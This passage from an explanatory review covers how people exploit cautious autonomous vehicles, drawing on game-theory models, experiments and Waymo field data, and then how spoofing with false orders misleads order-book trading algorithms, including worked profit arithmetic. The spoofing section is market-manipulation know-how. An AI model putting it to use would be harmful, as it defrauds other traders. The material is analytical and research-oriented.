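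Fox and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour for both sides must include some chance of a collision, but this depends on treating the two sides alike. The outcome where the car always yields and the pedestrian always goes is also an equilibrium, and nobody gets hurt. The model excludes such lopsided solutions where it can, because two equal players who can't communicate can't agree on who goes first. But a traffic law or a car's reputation for yielding can settle that. The model therefore shows how much collision risk a car must accept to win a share of its encounters when it can't influence people in any other way, but it doesn't show that a car has to compete for priority.

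A crash also usually does more harm to a pedestrian than to a car, and the side that would be harmed less gets to go first more often. Camara and Fox add that this could make a heavy SUV a rational purchase for someone in a hurry, at least until other drivers buy one too.

### Playing Chicken with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox tested the model on OpenPodcar2, a small self-driving vehicle that carries one person. They recruited 27 pedestrians and asked each to cross its path 20 times. Every half second, the vehicle recalculated its own position and the pedestrian's. If the two were on course to meet, it chose SLOW or FAST at random, using the model's probabilities.

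Safety rules shaped almost everything about the experiment. The researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. They slowed the pedestrians to match, by a factor of about three and a half, by making them place one foot on every floor tile. The vehicle's software was set to ignore pedestrians as obstacles, so a person on board held down a switch that cut the power when released. In the instructions, the researchers told participants about this person and said that if an emergency stop was needed, the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing would fail.

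The crossings produced 572 contested states, meaning moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided if both had kept going. Pedestrians won 57% of these and the vehicle won 43%. The experimenter kept the contests close by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, so these percentages don't estimate how often pedestrians would win on a street.

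Pedestrians almost never yielded at 4 metres and had nearly always yielded by the time they reached the crossing point, as the model predicts. The model fit best when it treated a crash as equivalent to losing just 3 seconds. The fit was worse within the last metre, where the model predicts that people yield about half the time, but almost all of them did.

A crash penalty of 3 seconds means that people would accept a collision to avoid a few seconds' delay. This makes sense for a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second, because a bump would have been unlikely to hurt anyone. It would be absurd for a real car at 50 km/h, which has about 4,800 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The figure may largely reflect discomfort at having a vehicle come very close, since the model applies the same penalty to a near miss and a collision in the crash boxes.

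The safety switch probably lowered the figure further. The operator on board made three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the switch. They had worked out that the vehicle would be stopped before it hit them and took advantage of that, which is the same kind of exploitation as cutting off a Waymo. A company that put this controller on the road with an automatic emergency brake as backup would have the same problem, because pedestrians could ignore the controller and rely on the brake.

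Earlier experiments also suggest that the fitted crash penalty depends heavily on the setting. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), 16 people played the model as a board game and cared more about saving time than about avoiding a crash. They collided more often when the winner got two chocolates and the loser one, even though a crash meant no chocolate for either. *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020) estimated that pairs of volunteers walking towards each other in a laboratory treated a crash as equivalent to about half a turn of delay. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could run them over, people behaved as if avoiding a crash was worth an almost unlimited delay, according to Camara and Fox's review.

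A designer therefore can't build the 3 seconds into a road car. The experiment also had no comparison group that met an always-yielding vehicle, so it doesn't show how much progress the vehicle gained from the random strategy. It does support the shape of the model's prediction, that people become more likely to yield as the distance closes.

### A car that punishes in the next round

A car that meets the same person repeatedly can respond to bad behaviour later, without risking a crash now. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game. A participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The one that started closer had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the 20 rounds. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two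 seconds they took to cross.

For 18 participants, the car was always cautious. It waited when it started further from the bridge. When it started closer, it drove onto the bridge but reversed off if the participant came on too. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying if the participant made the car reverse and then finished first, or blocked the car until the 26-second round ran out.

The other 37 participants met a car that was just as cautious until a participant bullied it. It honked during the bullying, and in the next round it punished the participant by taking the bridge first and crawling across, honking throughout. If the participant behaved, the car went back to cooperating. This strategy of answering each move with the same kind of move is called tit-for-tat.

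The researchers wanted a punishment that hurt the driver enough to matter without costing the car more than necessary. They called their solution a Stackelberg punishment. The car commits to a plan π_A and assumes that the driver will choose a best response to it, M(π_A). It then picks the plan that maximises

V_A(π_A, M(π_A)) subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

where V_A is the car's average payoff, V_B is the driver's and θ is a cap on what the driver can earn. Without the cap, this is the ordinary problem of a leader in a Stackelberg game, and the car's best plan is to take the bridge first every time. If the car cared only about hurting the driver, it would block the bridge forever. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents, which made the car hold the driver up for 18 seconds and then finish crossing.

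In the simplified version of the game used to compute the plan, a driver earns about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by letting the car go first at normal speed. Bullying therefore gains the driver about 2 cents, but the punishment in the next round costs 8 to 10 cents. A driver who understands the rule should bully only in the last round, when no punishment can follow.

About 15% of participants in both groups never bullied the car. The rest divided as follows:

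| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once only | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car (p = 0.0016). Most people in the punished group stopped after a few rounds. One participant wrote that a single punishment was enough, because "the car went agonizingly slow". Participants with the cautious car often knew they were behaving badly. Only 32% of them called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair. With the punishing car, 73% called their own driving fair, and 85% still called the car's driving fair.

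This is good evidence that a predictable penalty can reduce exploitation, though more than half of the people who bullied the punishing car once did so again. The experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn. Without honking, people didn't understand the car's behaviour. The game was also unusually favourable to punishment, since each participant met the same car 20 times in a row, with no one else on the bridge. On a real road, a punishing car would need to recognise the offender later, and it would hold up everybody queuing behind them.

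### Objections to threatening people

The most serious objection is to the threat of a collision. Camara and Fox, who helped develop Sequential Chicken, call it undesirable and unethical to program a car to crash occasionally. They point out that if somebody died because of a deliberate programming decision, a court might treat the decision as premeditation and the death as murder. Programming a car this way would also go against an engineer's basic duty to keep the public safe.

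They propose smaller, more frequent penalties. In the model, a rare crash and a frequent annoyance can deter people equally well. A pedestrian loses one second on average from a one in a million chance of losing a million seconds, or from a one in three chance of something as unpleasant as losing three seconds. The penalty they study most closely is driving near enough to make someone uncomfortable. They also suggest sounding the horn, spraying water and showing offenders on a screen, and cite reports of Chinese authorities using water and public displays against jaywalkers.

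Camara and Fox say that the legal status of small penalties is unclear, and compare them to Facebook's experiment of showing some users sad posts without their consent, which caused controversy in 2014. Driving close to people as a penalty also creates a safety problem, because the car gives up the distance that protects a pedestrian who trips. The penalty can also affect people who aren't exploiting the car. A small child or a blind person may step into the road without noticing the car, so the threat can't deter them.

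Targeting the penalty more precisely requires information about individuals. A fleet of cars could share the number plates of drivers who bully them, but identifying pedestrians would require face recognition. Camara and Fox note that European data protection law requires consent for processing data on individuals. If a car instead used people's age, gender or clothes to guess who was likely to push in, it could breach equality law.

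### Changing the payoffs through liability

Lawmakers can also change the payoffs, so the car can still be as careful as possible. In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2020) model this as a three-level game. The lawmaker moves first by choosing how to divide the cost of a crash. The manufacturer then decides how much to spend on safety, and human drivers decide how much care to take.

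If two vehicles take care c₁ and c₂, the expected loss when they meet is

L(c₁, c₂) = P(c₁, c₂) · T(c₁, c₂)

where P is the probability of a crash and T its severity. More care by either side reduces both. When a driverless car is already very careful, a human driver may therefore feel that extra care achieves little, and pay less attention. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when something else protects them from the consequences. It is a milder form of adaptation than deliberately cutting off a robotaxi, and drivers needn't even be aware of it. In simulations, Di and colleagues found that it could emerge when drivers believed the roads had become safer, and that a well-designed liability rule improved the overall outcome.

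Under comparative negligence, each side pays according to how far its care fell short of a legal standard. In a simple version with a standard of 10, a driver with a care level of 4 falls short by 6 and a car with a care level of 9 falls short by 1, so the driver would pay six sevenths of the damage. If the car met the standard, the driver would pay all of it. This gives drivers a reason to stay careful however careful the car is.

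Liability for crashes does much less to deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of a car that is almost certain to stop, and it deters them less as the car gets better at stopping. Suppose the car fails to stop once in 10 million times, and a crash is as bad for the pedestrian as losing a million seconds. Stepping out then loses the pedestrian a tenth of a second on average but saves 5 seconds. Making the pedestrian liable might make a crash twice as bad for them, but that only raises the average loss to a fifth of a second.

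A fine for stepping out could deter pedestrians without relying on the risk of a crash. To someone who values time at $20 an hour, a $200 fine is worth ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. If one crossing in 7,200 led to a fine, the average loss would cancel out the 5 seconds gained per crossing. Driverless cars already carry the cameras needed to enforce this, though using them to identify pedestrians would raise the same privacy questions as the punishing car.

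## What drivers and pedestrians do around real autonomous cars

The best evidence from real roads that people treat driverless cars differently comes from lane changes. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 25,906 traffic recordings that Waymo released to researchers. Each lasts about nine seconds and gives the positions of a Waymo and the vehicles around it ten times a second. In a cut-in, a human driver changes lanes and ends up close in front of another vehicle. The researchers' program found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 3,172 ahead of cars with human drivers.

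They measured the gap from bumper to bumper at the moment the car cutting in crossed into the lane.

| Gap at entry | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Drivers typically left the Waymo about 2 metres less room than they left other cars, but the two groups overlap a lot. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. Drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo were also going faster, at a median of 52 km/h compared with 38 km/h. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cut-ins where the car behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was then 7.51 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.25 metres ahead of other cars, a difference that a car at 50 km/h covers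 in an eighth of a second.

### Exploitation, lower perceived risk or neither

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a person, because they know that the Waymo won't speed up to close the gap. Others may have come to feel, correctly, that pulling in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably is less risky. Either way, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

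There were fewer cut-ins under 5 metres in front of the Waymo, which doesn't fit deliberate exploitation very well, since one would expect that to produce more. The researchers suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking keeps such small gaps from lasting. But they measured the gap at the moment of entry, so only braking before that moment could have widened it.

The paper also argues that drivers approached the Waymo at higher "closing speeds", which would suggest that they expected it to give way. But it calculates closing speed as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the Waymo. The typical driver was going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo and so was pulling away from it, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

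Drivers may also not have reacted to the Waymo as a driverless car at all. The gaps ahead of it cluster between 5 and 10 metres, with fewer very small ones and fewer large ones. A car that keeps a steady distance from the vehicle in front leaves other drivers a similar space to move into each time, whereas some human drivers tailgate and others hang back. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo's following distance could have affected the gaps, and that their data can't separate this effect from drivers' intentions.

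Comparisons of this kind can mislead when the mix of vehicles also changes. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator kept longer gaps when more of the traffic consisted of automated trucks. The share of following time they spent less than a second behind the vehicle in front fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. But they didn't change how closely they followed either trucks or cars. They always stayed further back from trucks, and with more trucks around they were more often behind one.

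The two groups of cut-ins in the Waymo comparison may also come from different kinds of traffic. The researchers kept only recordings in which the Waymo held at least 18 km/h for five seconds, but they describe no such requirement for the human-driven cars, which could be up to 75 metres away. Comparing cut-ins at the same speed doesn't ensure that the roads were similar, since 50 km/h is fast for a city street and slow for a motorway. The median of the smallest distance during the whole lane change was 12.1 metres for the Waymo, which is puzzling because it is larger than the median gap at entry, even though the lane change includes the moment of entry.

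The data are also fairly old. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so the recordings were probably made when far fewer people had encountered a robotaxi. They can't show whether gaps have shrunk since then, which would be the most useful thing to know about adaptation.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars allow at least 2 metres of extra space when a car in the next lane might cut in. The extra space would make each cut-in safer, but it could also give more drivers room to cut in.

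### What drivers do when they believe a car is driverless

Experiments can remove most of these confounders by keeping the car and its driving the same and changing only what people believe about it. Soni, Reddy and colleagues did this on a quiet road in the Netherlands in 2020 (*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 2022). Eighteen men drove their own cars and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius driven by the same professional. In some runs the Prius had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to hide his hands.

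Each participant waited beside the road as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants accepted shorter gaps when the Prius looked driverless. Later, some of them read a note saying that the car avoided risks and could accurately predict what other road users would do. Their average gap fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a reduction of about 14 metres at that speed. Others read that the car couldn't always detect its surroundings, but this made no significant difference to the gaps they accepted. These participants said they had counted on the person in the Prius to take over if something went wrong.

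The participants also overtook the Prius. They pulled back in 1.7 seconds ahead of the apparently driverless car before reading anything about it, and 1.3 seconds ahead after reading the favourable note. But they didn't follow it any more closely than the ordinary car. This suggests that they accepted shorter gaps only when the other car was behind them and would have to keep the distance. The comparison of following distances is weak, though, because each satellite position could be off by 4 metres.

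Showing a gap with a hand signal involves no danger and saves no time. In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) gave drivers a reason to hurry. Their 17 participants sat in a driving simulator at a stop sign and could pull into a gap so small that the car behind it would have to brake. The researchers told them that the automated cars were programmed to drive defensively and avoid collisions, but all the cars drove identically.

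| | Pulled in ahead of an automated car | Pulled in ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Time limit, with a bonus for meeting it | 89.0% | 69.4% |

When participants had nothing to gain from hurrying, they were no keener to pull out in front of the automated cars, but with money at stake they did so much more often. This is consistent with people exploiting caution when they gain from it. The statistical test (p = 0.002) probably overstates the certainty, because it appears to treat about 170 decisions as independent even though each person made about ten.

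### Why it matters what participants were told

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, noticed that Soni and colleagues and Trende and colleagues both found shorter gaps after telling participants how the automated car behaved. Three studies in which participants were not told this found no difference. Mohammad and colleagues suggested, as a hypothesis for later work to test, that the information might have caused the effect.

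Their own experiment fits the pattern. Thirty people in a simulator made about 3,400 decisions about whether to overtake a slow car with another vehicle approaching. They believed the oncoming vehicle was automated in half the trials and driven by an experimenter in a second simulator in the other half. In fact, the second simulator was not connected to anything, and the same software controlled the vehicle throughout. Participants overtook about equally often in both conditions. But a mistake would mean a head-on crash, and the oncoming vehicle was at least 240 metres away when it came into view, so they had little opportunity to exploit its caution.

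Adaptation, as defined here, comes from experience of the system. If people take shorter gaps only after a researcher has described the car as cautious, the experiment shows that they act on beliefs about driverless cars, but not that they form those beliefs by meeting the cars. Soni and Trende's participants saw an automated car that drove just like the ordinary one, so experience should have taught them that it was no more cautious.

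On a real street, people can get such information from a friend or from a video like Riley Rojas's. The experiments therefore test reasonably well what happens once a reputation has spread, but they show little about how it forms.

This pattern is weaker than it looks. Soni and colleagues found shorter gaps even before they gave participants either note, when they had only explained how to recognise the driverless car. Also, two of the three studies that found no difference tested pedestrians, while both studies that found one tested drivers, so the type of road user could explain the contrast just as well as the information does.

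The third of those studies, *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022), did find an effect, though of a different kind. It varied how the automated cars drove and whether people could recognise them. When the cars were recognisable, drivers needed larger gaps to merge in front of them in aggressive automated traffic than in defensive automated traffic. This is closer to evidence of learning, because people were responding to a real difference in how the cars behaved.

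Soni and colleagues also looked for changes over repeated meetings. When participants slowed down behind the driverless car before overtaking it, they pulled back in closer ahead of it as the trial went on (a correlation of −0.51). When they overtook without slowing down, there was no such trend. But the researchers handed out their notes before the last three of the six meetings with the driverless car, so the trend could reflect experience, the information in the notes, or both. Six meetings in one session are also far fewer than a driver would have over months of commuting among robotaxis, and Soni and colleagues call for longer studies.

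An average can also hide opposite reactions. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed how they drove around automated vehicles, but not all in the same way. Soni and colleagues cite a Chinese field test with ten drivers, in which people who trusted automated vehicles followed them more closely and sceptics stayed further back. Finding no average difference therefore doesn't rule out exploitation, because a few determined drivers can hold up a robotaxi many times a day even if everyone else is extra careful.

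### Waymo and Lyft cars at all-way stops

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) studies the situation that Rojas describes. It analyzes about 2,600 encounters recorded by Waymo and by driverless test cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran in Palo Alto. The encounters took place at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, so drivers partly negotiate who goes first.

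For each moment of an encounter, the researchers estimated which vehicle would reach the crossing point first if both kept their speed. Human drivers who were on course to arrive second ended up going first more often against Lyft's cars than against Waymo's. For Waymo, the researchers found no significant difference between encounters in which the human driver went first and those in which the Waymo did. That comparison could have missed a modest effect, since the Waymo data contained only 290 merging encounters, compared with 1,134 in the Lyft data.

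Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people bully Lyft's cars more, probably because those cars are more timid. Their evidence is how hard the second vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision. When a human driver went first and the two paths crossed, Lyft's cars had to brake at up to 0.65 m/s² on average and Waymo's at up to 0.39. But human drivers in the Lyft recordings had to brake at 0.61 when another human went first, and when merging, they had to brake slightly harder than Lyft's cars did. People were no rougher with Lyft's cars than with one another, at least by this measure.

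A driver can also gain the lead without pushing in, simply because an overly cautious car slows down early, and accepting an offered turn isn't bullying. The two companies' cars also drove in different cities, so local habits could explain part of the contrast.

The recordings show more clearly how much time a timid car loses. In the Lyft data, after a human driver had crossed, the next car reached the crossing point an average of 4.7 seconds later if a human was driving it and 7.4 seconds later if it was a Lyft autonomous car. In the Waymo data, the averages were 4.1 seconds for human drivers and 5.3 seconds for Waymo cars. Compared with human drivers, the Lyft cars therefore lost more than twice as much time per crossing as the Waymo cars did, whether or not anyone was trying to exploit them.

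### Reports from the streets

Rojas's account is one of the few in which a driver explains why she cuts off a robotaxi. Reports of people interfering with the cars are more common, but they rarely show how often it happens. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* describes an imaginary man in Phoenix who strolls in front of a Waymo against the signal, but it gives no figures for real incidents.

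The article notes that fines could in theory deter people from stepping out, but Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. It also argues that robotaxi companies avoid punishing people because the companies need public goodwill to keep operating. It proposes social pressure instead, such as a loud alarm or a remote operator telling the person to step away from the vehicle.

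Some interference is much more serious than a lost turn. Newser's *It's a Risk of Driverless Taxis That May Come as a Surprise* (2024) summarises a Washington Post report in which four Waymo passengers in San Francisco described harassment, often at night. In one case, a man who seemed to be holding a knife tried to get into the car. A human driver might have edged forward to escape, but if a car will never move towards a person, anyone can trap its passengers by standing in front of it.

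### The Waymos that didn't stop

Waymos don't always yield, however. In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself trying to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past him. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* adds that he did this within a week, and that many human drivers also drove through the crosswalk. These observations come from one person at one crossing, and we can't calculate how often Waymos failed to stop without knowing how many did stop.

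According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and may keep going if the cars beside them don't yield. Fowler had taken one step off the kerb and then stopped to see what the car would do. He argued that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

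If the cars do respond to forward motion, they give way to people who walk confidently into the road and drive past people who wait. A pedestrian who discovers this has a reason to commit to crossing and keep walking. People could therefore learn to step out more boldly because of a rule meant to keep the cars from stopping for everyone who lingers at the kerb. No one has shown that San Francisco's pedestrians have learned this.

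People who assume an autonomous car will always stop could get hurt if they don't leave it room to brake. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo that detected a child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but still hit the child. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if that is right, a car that brakes better than a human driver can still fail to stop in time.

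### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has meanwhile made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that they used to wait if another driver reached a stop sign at the same time. More recently, a Waymo at a four-way stop in San Francisco set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said the company needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

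Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but that explanation is hers, not Ludwick's. A timid car causes trouble in heavy traffic even if nobody exploits it. The article therefore shows that Waymo saw too much caution as a practical problem, but it doesn't show that people like Rojas forced the change.

The change does affect anyone who has learned to rely on the old behaviour, because their expectations can go out of date just as the car's assumptions about drivers can. In the stop-sign game, going first is worthwhile only if the car waits more than five times in six. If an update makes the car wait less often than that, a driver who still trusts its reputation will go first without knowing that waiting is now the better choice.

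People may notice such changes quickly. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley about a Waymo that startled him on a crosswalk by beginning to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. He immediately suspected that the company had made its cars more aggressive. But a driver who tests a robotaxi at a junction could discover such a change through a collision.

### Whether a driverless car should be recognisable

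One possible defence is to make driverless cars look like any others, so that drivers like Rojas can't single them out. Soni and colleagues' trial supports the idea, since a sticker, a fake sensor and an explanation of how to recognise the car were enough to shorten the gaps people accepted. But their paper also cites a 2020 simulator study in which labelling the automated car didn't change how people drove.

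Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on the car's reputation. People who recognised automated cars left more room when those cars drove aggressively than when they drove defensively. Being recognisable therefore exposes a timid car to exploitation, but it might lead people to treat an assertive one with some respect. If Waymo's cars become known for driving assertively, making them look like ordinary cars could remove that advantage.

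People may also need to recognise a driverless car for their own safety. When an automated car went first at the junctions Rahmani and colleagues studied, the human driver behind it generally needed to brake harder than when following another human. The researchers suspect drivers were unsure whether the car was yielding or proceeding. Warning drivers that a car might behave unusually could help them, but it would also help people like Rojas.

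For now, this choice is mostly theoretical, because the Waymos and Lyft cars in that study had large roof sensors that made them easy to spot without a label.

### What crash figures reveal about exploitation

Waymo reports that its cars have been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, and in 93% fewer that involved pedestrians. But in January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open.

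Even a perfect crash comparison would be a poor measure of how often people exploit the cars. When a driver cuts in and the Waymo brakes in time, the Waymo loses its place but there is no crash to count. The crash figures do include the effects of whatever extra risks people have been taking around Waymos, so if the company's numbers are right, those risks have not led to many injuries in crashes involving its cars. But when a Waymo stops for a jaywalker, a driver further back might brake suddenly and hit someone else, and that crash might not appear in Waymo's record.

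To measure exploitation directly, researchers would need to know how often a car had the right of way and lost it, how long it then waited, and whether this became more common as a neighbourhood got used to robotaxis. They would also need to compare periods with the same software, because an update that made the cars more assertive could hide that people had learned to push in.

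## How false orders mislead trading algorithms

Traders on a financial exchange can gain by giving an algorithm false information. They usually do this by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Spoofing works because many trading algorithms use other people's orders to predict prices, and an order meant to be canceled looks just like a sincere one.

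### Why algorithms read the order book

An order book is the public list of offers to buy and sell at each price that are still waiting for someone to accept them. The highest price that anyone offers to pay is the best bid, and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is the best ask. When buyers want many more shares than sellers are offering, the price often rises soon afterwards. A common measure of this is the imbalance,

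I = (B − A)/(B + A)

where B is the number of shares in buy orders and A is the number in sell orders, often counted only over the prices closest to the best bid and ask. It ranges from −1, when there are only sell orders, to 1, when there are only buy orders.

The imbalance can be a useful signal of the next price change in one stock and nearly worthless in another. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared the imbalance with the change in price one second later for five Nasdaq stocks on a single day in 2012. For Microsoft, an increase of 1 in the imbalance went with a price rise of 0.48 half-spreads (a half-spread is half the gap between the best bid and the best ask). The figure was 0.35 for Intel, and 0.03 or less for Apple, Amazon and Google, which had much wider gaps. One day of old data can't show how strong the relationship is now.

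An algorithm that trades on imbalance relies on a very simple behaviour model, namely that people who place buy orders want to buy.

### One false order, step by step

In an invented example, the best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.03, with 200 shares on each side. The imbalance is 0. A manipulator who owns 200 shares and wants to sell them places an order to buy 1,800 more at $9.99, intending to cancel it. The imbalance becomes

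(2,000 − 200)/(2,000 + 200) ≈ 0.82

A trading algorithm predicts from this that the price is about to rise, and bids $10.02 to buy before it does. The manipulator sells it the 200 shares and cancels the false order. The imbalance drops back to zero and the best bid returns to $10.00. The algorithm has paid the manipulator $4 more than the shares would have sold for at the original bid.

Until the manipulator cancels it, the false order is a real offer that anyone can accept. Suppose a large seller arrives first, uses up the honest bids and sells the manipulator all 1,800 shares at $9.99. If the manipulator can then resell them only at $9.95, the loss is $72, which wipes out the gains from 18 successful attempts. If this happens with probability q, the scheme makes money only when

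4(1 − q) > 72q

which means that q has to be below 1 in 19.

Two cents is also a generous assumption for the price jump. With a one-cent gap between bid and ask and Microsoft's figure of 0.48, the expected rise at an imbalance of 0.82 is only a fifth of a cent, or about 40 cents on 200 shares. The scheme would then lose money if more than about one attempt in 180 went wrong. A manipulator must therefore trade large amounts, repeat the trick many times, and keep the risk of an unwanted purchase very low.

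Placing the false order below the best bid lowers that risk, because sellers trade with the higher bids first, but it also weakens the effect. Nandi and colleagues measured this in ABIDES, a market simulator in which the other simulated traders choose how to react. False orders one tick (the smallest price step) from the best price moved the price by 0.49 half-spreads after five seconds. Orders five ticks away moved it by only 0.16, although they changed the imbalance by the same amount. Larger orders moved the price only slightly more. Those that changed the imbalance by 0.50 moved it by 0.53 half-spreads, compared with 0.46 for those that changed the imbalance by 0.15.

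Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, express the same trade-off in a small example. Someone wants to buy two shares and can wait for the price to move. If it rises with probability p, the shares cost 19 + 4p on average. A false sell order lowers that probability to p′, but with probability q somebody accepts it, and undoing the unwanted sale costs 1. The false order is therefore worth placing only if

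4(p − p′) > q

Reducing the chance of a rise from 50% to 40% saves 0.4, so it pays if the risk of an unwanted sale is below 40%.

In Tao and colleagues' full model, spoofing is more likely to be profitable when the order book starts out balanced, because a false order then changes the imbalance more. In the first example, the false order for 1,800 shares raised the imbalance from 0 to 0.82, but a second one of the same size would raise it only to 0.90. The model also assumes that the market always reacts to imbalance in the same way, so no one in it learns that some orders are false.

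### Traders who read the book and traders who ignore it

Traders who know about spoofing can protect themselves by ignoring the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) uses a simulated market to study whether they would do so. In this market, 28 or 65 ordinary traders buy and sell a single security over 10,000 time steps. Each has a private, somewhat unreliable estimate of the security's final value. Some traders set their prices from that estimate alone, so false orders can't mislead them directly.

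The other traders also read the book. They don't calculate the imbalance, but estimate the chance that a bid at price P will find a seller:

f(P) = (T + A)/(T + A + R)

Here T is the number of recent bids at P or below that led to a trade, A is the number of sell orders at P or below, and R is the number of bids at P or above that failed. If T + A is 8 and R is 2, the estimated chance of buying at P is 80%. If eight false bids then go unanswered, R rises to 10 and the estimate falls to 8/18, or 44%, so the trader bids higher to raise that estimate.

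In Wang and Wellman's simulations, the manipulator arrives at step 1,000 and keeps a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid. That is far more than each side of the order book held on average, which was 12 units in markets with 28 traders and 30 units in markets with 65. For each setting, they ran 20,000 pairs of simulations that were identical except for the false bid. The false bid raised prices in every market that included traders who read the order book.

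*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), an extended study with the same title as the earlier one, gives the losses from spoofing. In markets with 28 traders, those who read the order book together lost an average of 184, or about 1% of everyone's total gains from trading, while those who ignored it gained 19. With 65 traders, the readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. Traders who ignore the book benefit because they can sell to readers who are overpaying.

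The false orders added only about 4 to the manipulator's average profit. When it bought one unit, pushed up the price for 1,000 steps and then sold, it made an average of 206.1 with 28 traders, compared with 201.8 for the same trade without false orders. With 65 traders, it made 50.5 instead of 46.3. Selling more than one unit might have earned it more. But the simulated manipulator reacts instantly to every change, so nobody can accept its false bid, though a real manipulator would risk having it accepted. Gu (2024) tested more sophisticated strategies in a similar market, including one learned by trial and error, and found that they did more damage than the simple one.

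Both studies then let the traders adapt by choosing among four strategies that use the order book and seven that ignore it, and the researchers looked for Nash equilibria. The table shows some of the 2021 results for 65 traders. Where a cell has two figures, the researchers found more than one equilibrium.

| Changes in the security's value | Traders' own estimates | Readers without spoofing | Readers with spoofing | Total gains without spoofing | Total gains with spoofing |
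|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 94% | 74% or 80% | 42,946 | 43,103 or 43,061 |
| Medium | Fair | 56% | 52% | 42,745 or 42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large | Good | 37% | 0% or 29% | 42,455 | 39,502 or 41,815 |
| Large | Fair | 32% or 37% | 0% | 42,144 or 42,383 | 40,091 |

Most algorithms that read the order book keep doing so despite spoofing when the security's value is fairly steady and their own estimates of it are poor, because they can learn a lot from other traders' orders. When the value changes sharply, old orders quickly go out of date, so the book is less useful even without spoofing. In those conditions, spoofing can lead all of these algorithms to stop reading it.

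Traders who ignore the order book can't be misled by false orders, but they also lose the information in honest ones. In the last row of the table, total gains fell by about 5% when everyone stopped reading the book. They fell much less in markets where some traders kept reading it despite being misled. But the book isn't always valuable to traders as a group. Wang and colleagues found that total gains were slightly higher when nobody could read it in two of the 65-trader markets where traders' own estimates were poor.

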